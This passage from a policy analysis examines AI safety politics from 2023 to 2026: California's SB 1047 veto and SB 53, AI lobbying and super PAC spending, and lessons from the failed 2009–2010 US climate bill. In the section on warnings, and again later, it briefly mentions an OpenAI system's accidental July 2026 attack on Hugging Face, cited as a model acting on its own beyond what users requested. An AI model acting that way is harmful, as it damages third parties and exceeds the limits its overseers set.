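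If lobbying or political ambition decided the veto, more careful warnings about catastrophe would probably not have saved the bill. The request for evidence in the veto message fits the overreach theory better, since one might expect it from a politician who had heard dire predictions and seen nothing happen.

### Warnings about biological weapons

Leicht's main example of a warning that backfired is AI-assisted bioterrorism. Advocates used it because it made AI risk tangible to policymakers. They usually hedged in writing, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage, and some officials came away thinking the danger was more urgent than it was. When tests then suggested that existing models gave little help, advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility.

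In one such test, published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation had teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a chatbot as well. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Any claim to senators that the models of 2023 were already dangerous in this way was therefore overstated.

Warnings about the following few years have held up better. According to Kohler and Klaus, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". In May 2025 the company put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July. Both companies described these steps as precautions and lacked definitive evidence that their models could give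 a novice that much help, so the biological warnings remain unproven.

The warnings about hacking look much stronger. SB 1047 named cyberattacks as a critical harm, and in August 2024 NetChoice's group called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might well have qualified.

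It is hard to say how much credibility advocates lost. Leicht names no official who stopped listening, and opponents would have called the risks speculative whatever advocates had said. The events of 2026 are a better test, because three senators began negotiating a safety bill within days of one researcher's resignation. If people in Washington had learned to ignore warnings about AI, they should have been slower to believe new ones, so any loss of credibility was either small or temporary.

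### Lobbying from 2023 to 2026

AI companies spent much more on federal lobbying after 2023, but no single source covers the whole period.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | – | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | less than in the first half of 2026 | $3.6 million |
| Meta, on all subjects | $19.2 million | $26.3 million | – | – |
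| All lobbyists' income from AI work | – | – | almost $130 million | – |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap (2026) and are rough, since its total for the big technology companies does not match its figures for the individual companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The 2026 column is the sum of the first quarter, from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second, from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Fortune (2026) counts 307 lobbyists working for six AI and technology companies in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

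OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold in the year of SB 1047. The increase may not have been a reaction to the bill, since the figures exclude what companies spent in Sacramento, and OpenAI was also growing fast and had other business in Washington. Companies evidently lobby even without a strict federal proposal. Lobbyists' income from AI work was 38 percent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, although the administration was by then removing rules.

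The totals also include lobbying in favor of regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters of 2026 and lobbied on AI safety standards, among other subjects.

The cryptocurrency industry's political spending suggests that the AI backlash might have happened without any talk of catastrophe. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's spending on the 2026 elections at $170 million, about twice what AI groups spent. The crypto industry's main political committee had already taken credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. The industry faced ordinary financial regulation, without warnings of human extinction, and had a lot of money at stake, as AI companies do. An industry may need some threat of regulation before it organizes, but the threat doesn't need to be extreme.

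### The 2026 election campaigns

Two networks of super PACs came to fight over AI rules. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures Stan cites.

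Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. When Bores ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's side defeated Bores without gaining an obvious opponent of frontier safety laws. Bores said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

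Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, so the national swing to the Democrats explains the results at least as well as voters' views on AI do. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) found that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, though most of that money came from crypto. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

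An organized and well-funded opposition persisted after SB 1047, as Leicht predicted. It has been less successful at stopping laws, since all three state frontier safety laws passed after Leading the Future launched. But the network may have influence that a count of laws would miss, because a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might write a weaker frontier bill or none at all.

### SB 53, a year later

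SB 53 makes a good comparison because Wiener wrote both bills and Newsom decided on both, exactly a year apart.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
| Unreasonably risky models | Developers may not release them | No general ban |
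| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

The simplest reading is that the governor signed SB 53 because it was more modest than SB 1047, which he had vetoed. Just after the veto, Ball advised supporters to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces, and suggested audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. SB 53 combined whistleblower protections and transparency. Lofgren and Eshoo had also approved of those two parts of SB 1047 while opposing the bill as a whole. Wiener kept roughly what some critics had said they could accept.

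Others think the fight over SB 1047 made SB 53 possible. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to help develop better rules. The group included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of the bill. Its June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and Wiener used it in writing SB 53. Without SB 1047, the group would probably not have existed. Companies had also spent months saying they supported safety but not SB 1047, which made a lighter bill harder for them to oppose.

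SB 1047 also won its supporters new allies. Astral Codex Ten reports unexpectedly friendly coverage in socialist magazines, and suggests that opposing large technology companies had shown the left that safety advocates weren't working for those companies. Some supporters warned companies that the next bill would be much tougher, but this turned out to be wrong, at least in California.

Federal policy had changed as well. In August 2024 OpenAI could point to Biden's executive order as a reason to leave frontier models to Washington. A year later the order had been revoked. Newsom had conceded in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified "absent federal action by Congress", and Congress still hadn't acted.

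Two bills are too few to show whether SB 53 became law because its duties were weaker or because the fight over SB 1047 had helped its supporters prepare. The weaker duties are probably the main reason Newsom signed, since the bill dropped what companies disliked most. The earlier fight better explains why Wiener had a text, a coalition and an expert report ready so soon. Neither explanation fits the claim that SB 1047 made later laws harder to pass, unless SB 53 would have been stricter without SB 1047.

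### Whether radical demands hurt moderate ones

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme members on its moderates a radical flank effect. It can be positive if the extremists make moderates look reasonable, or negative if they discredit the whole movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate civil rights organizations rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. Donors apparently wanted to strengthen the moderates.

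Newer research on public opinion points the same way. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments with descriptions of invented animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more if the movement also had a radical one. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth.

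Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably caused the Democrats to lose the 1968 presidential election.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderates look better, while a radical agenda alone did not. The groups Weiss-Blatt lists had radical agendas but used ordinary tactics, mostly reports and lobbying. The experiments therefore suggest that a call for a 20-year pause had little effect on public support for SB 1047, but they don't show how it affected a governor, an investor or a congressional office.

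A positive effect also requires people to tell moderates and radicals apart. Weiss-Blatt treats SB 1047 and the strictest proposals as products of one movement, and many opponents probably did too. The Center for AI Safety made the two easier to conflate by proposing a very low threshold for open-source models before its lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, which set a high one.

### What would show causation

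The best evidence would be dated records of why opponents organized. Emails between donors, or early plans for Leading the Future, could show whether SB 1047 prompted them to organize or only gave them an example to use, but little of this is public. Interviews with the same legislators in 2023 and 2025 could show whether they had come to trust safety advocates less. Neither Leicht nor Weiss-Blatt offers such evidence, and both rely mostly on the order of events and their own knowledge of the debate.

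The order of events counts against much of the claim. France turned against binding rules before SB 1047 existed, and Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order before California's legislature had passed the bill. Their stated objections were that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", not that warnings of catastrophe had proved false. Critics could still blame the open letters and proposals of 2023 for both decisions, but they would need evidence that these mattered more than money and party politics.

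If strict early bills create lasting opposition, a state that starts with a modest bill should face less of it. New York had not had a frontier bill vetoed, and the final RAISE Act was close to SB 53, but passing a modest law did not protect its co-author, who became the industry's main target in the 2026 elections. The opposition was national by then, so we can't tell from New York what would have happened if California had never tried a strict bill.

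## The comparison with US climate policy, 2007 to 2010

Between 2007 and 2010, American environmental groups tried to avoid the backlash that strict climate demands might provoke by negotiating a moderate bill with industry in advance. They chose a policy that a Republican president had once backed, recruited large companies and made large concessions, but the bill died in the Senate. Congress passed a big climate law twelve years later, and a hostile government has since undone much of it. People who plan AI policy can learn from this history, but the lesson depends a lot on whether they stop at the failed bill, the later law or its partial reversal.

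### From a favorable moment to a dead bill

Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. A company needs a permit for every ton it emits, and companies can buy and sell permits. The limit falls over time, and because permits can be traded, the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts.

Congress had used cap and trade in 1990, with the support of President George H. W. Bush, to reduce the pollution that causes acid rain. The program cost less than expected. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013) describes how that success made cap and trade the favorite plan of moderate environmentalists for greenhouse gases too.

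By 2007 the politics looked promising. In February the UN's climate panel called the planet's warming "unequivocal". In March, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming, up from 26 percent three years earlier. In April the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate them without a new law. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, favored cap and trade.

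The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) brought together more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of large environmental groups. Members paid $100,000 a year and spent two years negotiating a detailed plan, which they published days before Obama took office.

House Democrats Henry Waxman and Ed Markey built their bill on that plan. It would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. To win over the electricity industry, the sponsors gave utilities 35 percent of the permits for free, while oil refiners got 2 percent. The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, so it would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*.

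That summer, protesters from the new conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at local meetings. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it could cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The EPA estimated $80 to $111, according to EESI (2009), an environmental policy institute. Few voters could judge between the two figures, since only 24 percent said in a May Rasmussen poll that they understood what cap and trade meant.

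Supporters had hoped for a signed law before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen in December 2009. Obama arrived without one, and the summit produced only a non-binding accord.

The last serious attempt to pass a climate bill in the Senate came from the Democrat John Kerry, the independent Joe Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham. They offered more offshore drilling, and in return three oil companies agreed to endorse the bill and the industry's main lobby promised not to campaign against it. Then, in April 2010, a drilling rig working for BP, one of the three companies, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and environmentalists could no longer accept more drilling. Graham, who was also in a separate dispute with the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, and angry with him over it, withdrew within days. Reid gave up in July without holding a vote.

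### Insiders without an organized public

Skocpol thinks USCAP's strategy was wrong from the start. Companies could help write the bill while also belonging to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions. They expected business to bring Republican votes. They treated the public as an audience for advertising about "green jobs" and gave it no part in shaping the law.

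Her main comparison is with health care reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health reformers had a coalition of unions and local groups, Health Care for America Now, which pressured members of Congress in their districts. The coalition spent about $47 million over two years. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone spent $80 to $100 million a year, mostly on advertising.

She also argues that the Republican Party had changed without the insiders noticing. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes, and the gap between the parties' averages grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. Skocpol dates the later shift among Republican voters to 2007, when Fox News began to present climate science as a hoax. Tea Party activists then made compromise dangerous by backing challengers to Republicans who seemed too moderate. Legal Planet's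 *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) says only that Fox's campaign coincided with the change in Republican opinion.

The evidence that Republicans turned against climate policy is much stronger than the evidence that an organized public would have saved the bill. Democrats passed health reform without Republican votes, but the climate bill needed some because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to vote against it. A network like the health reformers' might have won over some of those Democrats, but it is hard to see how it would have won over a Republican senator who feared primary voters.

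### Recession, Senate rules, Obama and oil money

Eric Pooley defends the USCAP alliance in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He wrote a history of the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of the alliance. Pooley says the alliance ended big business's veto over climate bills and was the main reason the House passed one. Campaigners had also planned to organize the public, but they had little time and did it badly. Pooley accuses Skocpol of hindsight bias for treating that failure as the plan. A critic in Time magazine added that health reform was itself a bargain among insiders.

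Skocpol's account also competes with several other explanations.

The House passed a climate bill during the economic crisis, and Congress passed health reform, although many campaigners told Skocpol that no climate bill could have passed at such a time. Public concern about climate change had begun to fall in mid-2007, before the recession started. The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins, whose work Skocpol uses, found that the economy had only a modest effect on this concern, and that what politicians of each party said and did about climate change had the largest effect.

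In a reply published by Grist, the climate writer Joe Romm blames Obama for putting health care first and never giving a major national speech on climate. Skocpol answers that the climate bill moved faster than health reform in 2009. In *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, also in Grist, David Roberts calls Obama a "sideshow" who could not have changed the result.

**The 60-vote rule.** A procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some laws by simple majority instead of 60 votes. Romm considers the failure to use it probably the biggest blunder. According to Pooley's book, Reid was considering it until two USCAP leaders talked him out of it. One of them, the head of a power company, saw the 60-vote threshold as insurance against a strict bill. There was also little support for reconciliation in the Senate. Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap and trade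 debate*, points to an April 2009 vote in which 26 Democrats supported ruling it out for climate legislation. Democrats then had 58 seats, so at most 32 of them wanted to keep the option, at least 18 short of the 50 votes needed for the vice president to break a tie.

Pooley says the oil industry joined the fight in earnest in summer 2009 and "blew the climate campaign away". Brulle estimates, however, that opponents had spent considerably less than environmental groups over recent decades. The opponents spent their money on politics and public opinion, while environmental groups spent most of theirs on developing solutions.

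The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) blames the failure of cap and trade on the attempt to disguise a price on carbon. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?*, doubts that a mistake is needed to explain the failure, because defenders of the status quo nearly always win in Congress.

Together, the Senate's rules and the change in the Republican Party probably explain most of the outcome. The rules meant that the bill needed Republican votes just as Republicans stopped supplying them, and it might have survived either obstacle alone.

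### What lasted after 2010

State programs did well. In November 2010, when Republicans won the US House, California voters rejected a proposal to suspend the state's climate law. California started its own cap-and-trade program in 2013 and in 2025 extended it to 2045. A group of northeastern states has capped power plant emissions since 2009, and Washington State began a program in 2023.

The federal government fell back on the Clean Air Act. In December 2009 the EPA had found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it used this "endangerment finding" to limit emissions from vehicles. The Supreme Court blocked Obama's rules for power plants before they took effect, and the Biden administration issued new ones in 2024. Waxman and Markey's bill would have stopped the EPA from using the Clean Air Act to limit carbon emissions from existing coal plants, so its failure at least let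 the EPA keep this power.

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. Democrats passed it through reconciliation with no Republican votes. The law did not cap emissions and relied mainly on tax credits and other subsidies for clean energy.

Bill Scher, writing in Washington Monthly, credits Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the senator whose vote Democrats needed. Manchin won support from some energy companies, and even the head of ExxonMobil praised the deal. The oil lobby and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, but because business was not united, they ran no big advertising campaign. Scher concludes that Democrats win on climate when they divide business, and that the 2010 attempt nearly worked. Sierra's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act* gives more attention to activists, and quotes the campaigner Bill McKibben, who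 concluded that the fight was about "money and power", not evidence.

Both accounts may understate how much the law's design mattered. Subsidies don't raise anyone's energy bill, so opponents could not easily call them a tax on families.

The subsidies lasted about three years in their original form. In July 2025 Republicans passed a budget law that ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and cut short those for wind and solar power, though it kept others, such as those for nuclear power. The Senate had just removed the ban on state AI laws from the same bill.

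The EPA then repealed climate regulations. On 12 February 2026 it withdrew the endangerment finding and repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, *Final Rule*, 2026). On 14 September it repealed most of the 2024 rules for power plants and proposed to repeal all the remaining ones (EPA release, 2026). Sources told CBS News that the September rule could also prevent future administrations from regulating these emissions (*EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*, 2026). Courts may still reverse some of these actions, as challenges to both repeals were under way on 19 November (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026).

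Democrats passed the 2022 law's subsidies through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, and Republicans were later able to cut them the same way. The usual claim that statutes last because they are hard to repeal therefore needs qualifying. A frontier safety law could hardly be passed through reconciliation, which is for taxes and spending, so it would be harder both to pass and to repeal.

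### Where AI policy resembles climate policy

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI governance is stuck where climate policy was before cap and trade, with many national strategies and voluntary promises. It points to the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005 with too many permits and a price crash. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws the more modest lesson that AI safety may have to rely on whatever is politically possible. It argues that carbon pricing was elegant but hard to enact, and that most progress on climate came from standards, subsidies and research grants. The rest of the comparison in this section is inferred from the two histories, except for the points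 about speed credited below.

AI safety advocates used an insider strategy much like that of the climate advocates. They also relied on access to leaders and on companies that said they wanted rules, and those companies could hedge as USCAP's members did. OpenAI, for example, asked for mandatory federal rules after one of its founders helped fund Leading the Future.

Partisanship over AI resembles partisanship over climate policy in Congress but not yet among voters, which should worry safety advocates more than it reassures them. Until 2006, Republican and Democratic voters differed by only 10 to 15 points on whether the country spent too little on the environment, while the gap between their representatives' voting scores had already passed 60 points. Republican voters could therefore keep supporting AI safety rules while Republicans in Congress solidly oppose them, and that support could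 fade quickly if conservative media turned against the rules. It helps that Republicans still sponsor bills on frontier AI, whereas by 2010 no Republican senator would support any version of the climate bill. AI therefore looks more like climate policy in the mid-2000s, when McCain was still sponsoring cap and trade.

States kept acting on both climate and AI after the federal government stopped. The Waxman-Markey bill would have suspended state cap-and-trade programs from 2012 to 2017, much as the FRONTIER Act would override state frontier safety laws. Climate advocates were arguably lucky not to trade state programs for a federal law, given what has since happened to federal climate policy. A similar trade for AI would be worse if the federal law depended heavily on officials who might decline to enforce it.

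### Where the comparison fails

Climate advocates waited twelve years for another chance in Congress, while AI advocates had one little more than a year after the Paris summit. But AI is also changing much faster. *Governing the unprecedented* argues that AI's supposedly long-term dangers, such as autonomous hacking, are already short-term. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career on climate, warns that AI safety advocates may have less time to learn the same lessons.

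The time available to solve a problem also affects whether a weak law is worth having. McKibben argues in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that partial measures help less when a problem has a time limit, and that a small carbon price would no longer achieve what it could have a decade or two earlier. The European carbon market is evidence against this view, because a weak law gave regulators something to strengthen. State AI laws have also been strengthened over time so far, with Illinois adding audits to California's template within a year. But if dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, gradual strengthening may come too late.

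A national carbon cap would have covered power plants, refineries and factories across the country, and nearly every member of Congress had some in their district. A frontier safety law binds only a few developers, which makes it easier to enforce and leaves most members with no local employer to protect. But a few rich companies can also organize against it quickly. These companies are already divided, with Anthropic funding one side of the super PAC fight. Scher considers such division essential, and it exists without much effort from advocates.

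**Costs to consumers.** Households would not see the cost of a frontier safety law on their electricity bills. Opponents have to warn about lost innovation or China instead, which is less personal than warning of a $3,100 annual cost. Skocpol wanted to send most of the revenue from a carbon price to citizens as annual checks, so that they would have a reason to defend the law. That remedy would not work for an AI safety law, which raises no comparable revenue and whose main benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen.

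**Sudden incidents.** Brulle and his colleagues found that severe weather had no significant effect on public concern about climate change. Skocpol's explanation is that a storm is not "self-interpreting", because the people who see it as a sign of global warming are mostly those who already believe in global warming. An AI attack with an obvious victim and culprit, like the one on Hugging Face, needs much less interpreting.

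The 2010 oil spill also had obvious victims and an obvious culprit, and it helped defeat the climate bill. The senators had won Graham's and the industry's cooperation by conceding on drilling, which the spill made unacceptable to environmentalists. An AI accident could similarly undo a bargain that depended on trusting the company at fault. OpenAI's July accident did not, but Congress had not finished a deal by then.

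### Stopping in 2010, 2022 or 2026

By July 2010, three years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars had produced no federal climate law, and the election that followed made one less likely. On that evidence alone, Skocpol's advice to build a mass movement seems sensible, but so does giving up on Congress or concluding that the concern of 2007 was a passing shock.

By August 2022, the same campaign looked like an early attempt that fell short. Attention had returned, and Democrats had a procedure that needed no Republican votes and a design that voters disliked less. Scher could reasonably conclude that bargaining with business had been right all along. Yglesias had argued a year earlier that funders misapplied Skocpol's advice by paying for groups that looked like a mass movement but lacked the members. If he was right, the 2022 climate law passed without the movement she considered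 necessary. The lesson of 2022 seems to be that advocates need patience and a ready proposal.

As of December 2026, federal climate policy is weaker again. Congress has cut the subsidies, the EPA has withdrawn the finding its vehicle rules depended on, and the most durable American cap-and-trade programs are run by states. It is too early to conclude from this that one party's victory lasts only if that party wins the next election, or that advocates should have put more into state law or held out for Republican votes. The courts could still restore the EPA's rules, and some solar farms and factories built with the subsidies will keep running whatever Congress does.

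AI strategists face the same problem with a much shorter record. Someone judging the 2023 surge in February 2025, just after the Paris summit, was in roughly the same position as a climate campaigner in late 2010. Congress passed no federal climate law for years after that, but it eventually did, so a campaigner who had ruled one out would have been wrong.

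## Judging the 2023 strategy by what was known at the time

Giving up on federal climate law may still have been reasonable in 2010, given what campaigners knew then. AI safety advocates' 2023 strategy should also be judged by what they knew at the time. It looked bad after Trump revoked Biden's order and somewhat better once attention returned in 2026, though the decisions had not changed.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

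Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. The students rated the thinking behind each one from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that killed 8 percent of patients. Although both versions of the case stated the same risk, students gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 if they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 if they read that the man had died.

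Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The true effect may have been larger, because each student saw both versions and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. The sample was tiny, at twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and also found that outcomes affect how people judge decisions.

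Hindsight bias makes people who know what happened think it was more likely beforehand than it seemed at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 2003 reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff describes giving people a short account of a war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some people nothing about the ending and told the others that one of the four was the true one, varying which. Those told nothing gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and those told the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four different events, being told an ending raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

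In Fischhoff's second experiment, people tried to answer as if they didn't know how events had turned out, and still overestimated what they would have known. This is a reason to rely more on documents from 2023 than on anyone's memory of that year. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work and one successful one, which repeated the second experiment with 890 people.

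Someone who now says that Trump was always going to win in 2024 is probably showing hindsight bias. Even people who accept that the election was a toss-up show outcome bias if they think less of the advocates because they lost it.

### What a fair review asks

A good decision made under uncertainty can turn out badly. A surgeon who performs that heart operation on 100 patients should expect about eight of them to die, even without making any mistakes.

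Outcomes are still useful, as Baron and Hershey explain. If we don't know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Results also help with later decisions of the same kind. When Newsom signed SB 53 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025) exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, planners learned how soon a policy window can reopen. They should use that knowledge in 2026, but it can't show that anyone should have waited in 2024.

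A fair review of the 2023 strategy has to establish what advocates knew, what they could easily have found out, and what else they could have done. Critics tend to neglect the alternatives. Biden's executive order was more fragile than a statute, for example, but the only realistic alternatives were a different order or none. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the administration relied on its executive powers because Congress could not agree on legislation.

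In December 2024, Leicht suggested a more plausible alternative, which was for advocates to concentrate on building the new AI safety institutes, funding them and establishing them in law. Founding an institute provokes much less opposition than passing a binding rule, and a government body with a good reputation would have influence when the next policy window opened. Advocates could have chosen this in 2023, since governments were setting up the institutes anyway. But establishing the American institute in law would also have required Congress to act.

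### Odds on the 2024 election

The last forecasts before the presidential election were nearly even. Harris won 50.015 percent of 80,000 simulations in Nate Silver's model, according to Liu (2024), in *Nate Silver's final forecast*. 538 (2024) gave Harris 50 chances in 100 and Trump 49. Burrowes (2024), in *DDHQ Leans Slightly To Trump In Final Forecast*, reports that another model slightly favored Trump and that betting markets put his chance above 60 percent. Bettors had switched between the candidates in the final days, but Fortune (2024) observed that polls had shown a nearly even race for weeks.

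At least one model was much more confident. Using data from 100 days before the vote, it gave Harris only a 25 percent chance, according to ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*. It now looks like the best of the models, but one election is weak evidence of that. It gave Trump a 75 percent chance and the others gave him about 50 percent, so his win was only 1.5 times as likely under its forecast as under theirs.

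All these forecasts came too late to guide anyone in 2023. Advocates had no polls from the final campaign and didn't yet know Harris would be the candidate, so they had little reason to assume odds far from even.

### Warnings that the order could be revoked

People pointed out the weakness of Biden's order the week he signed it. MeriTalk's *Eyes Turn to Congress for Action to Reinforce AI Order* warned that a successor could cancel it "by the stroke of a pen", and quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, saying Congress now had to "augment, expand, and cement" it. Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) also warned that later administrations could cancel the order, and predicted that it would probably be the country's only AI law for a long time unless Congress somehow united. This prediction overestimated how long the order would last but was nearly right about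 Congress. Seeing the order's weakness didn't require inside knowledge, since Richards had described executive orders as impermanent in 2021.

Within weeks of Biden's AI executive order, Trump had specifically threatened to repeal it. Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel it "on day one", and The Washington Times (2024) dates the rally to December 2023. The Republican platform repeated the promise the following July. *One Year Into Biden's AI Order* (Wang, 2024), published six days before the election, said the result was expected to affect federal AI policy significantly. When Trump kept his promise, Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025) called the move "not unexpected".

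From December 2023, the order's chance of surviving was roughly the Democrats' chance of winning the 2024 election, or about half. Anyone who read the news could have worked this out, but that alone doesn't make the order a mistake.

### Odds on SB 1047

While SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a veto at 77 percent. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* shows a 23 percent chance of the bill becoming law, 17 percent with his signature and 6 percent without it. The traders were using play money, so the prices are only a rough guide.

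At another point they had put a veto at about 50 percent, and some people thought even that was too high. The forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* opens by noting that about 15 percent of bills get vetoed. One reply estimated 80 percent, because Newsom would not want to anger large technology companies or Nancy Pelosi, whose public opposition to a state bill was very unusual. Another estimated 60 percent and suspected that few bills reaching Newsom had drawn so many Democratic "no" votes. In August the Center for AI Safety, which backed the bill, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #40* that the decision was "still up in the air". A veto can't have greatly surprised the bill's supporters.

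These odds covered only the final step. When Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, it still had to pass both chambers. Based on the usual success rate of state bills, 15 percent would have been a reasonable first guess at its chance of success.

The milder SB 53 had much better odds a year later. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, estimated a roughly 75 percent chance that the bill would be signed by the end of September 2025. Some of that improvement may have come from the fight over SB 1047, so we can't infer from the estimate what a mild bill's odds would have been in 2024.

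### Barnett's argument and the replies

Two days after Biden signed the order, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that the effective altruism community had underestimated everyone else. Many of the community's stories about AI assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would do little until it was too late. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, had argued in 2017 that no event would serve as a "fire alarm", after which everyone could openly agree that it was time to act. Yet the order, the Bletchley summit, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement had all come while AI was still fairly harmless.

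Barnett concluded that substantial regulation would probably come without any special push, so advocates should worry less about whether rules would exist and more about whether they would be good. Barnett also gave a numerical forecast, which was rare in this debate, of a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. That forecast could still come true.

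Some commenters went further. One wrote that AI risk was now a semi-mainstream political issue and that "the genie can't be put back in the bottle". Another thought AI safety was an exception to the rule that politicizing a cause makes it harder to achieve. Ulrik Horn was more cautious, suggesting that politicians might be acting partly because of work that effective altruists had funded, in which case attention could fall if the funding fell.

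The most useful reply came from Harrison Durland, who asked for case studies or base rates on how often this much political talk leads to action. Durland feared that action would be "delayed, watered down, and/or diverted to less-existential risks" before the government moved on to its next crisis. That was a fair description of events by 2025, when Congress had not acted, SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, and states were turning their attention to chatbots.

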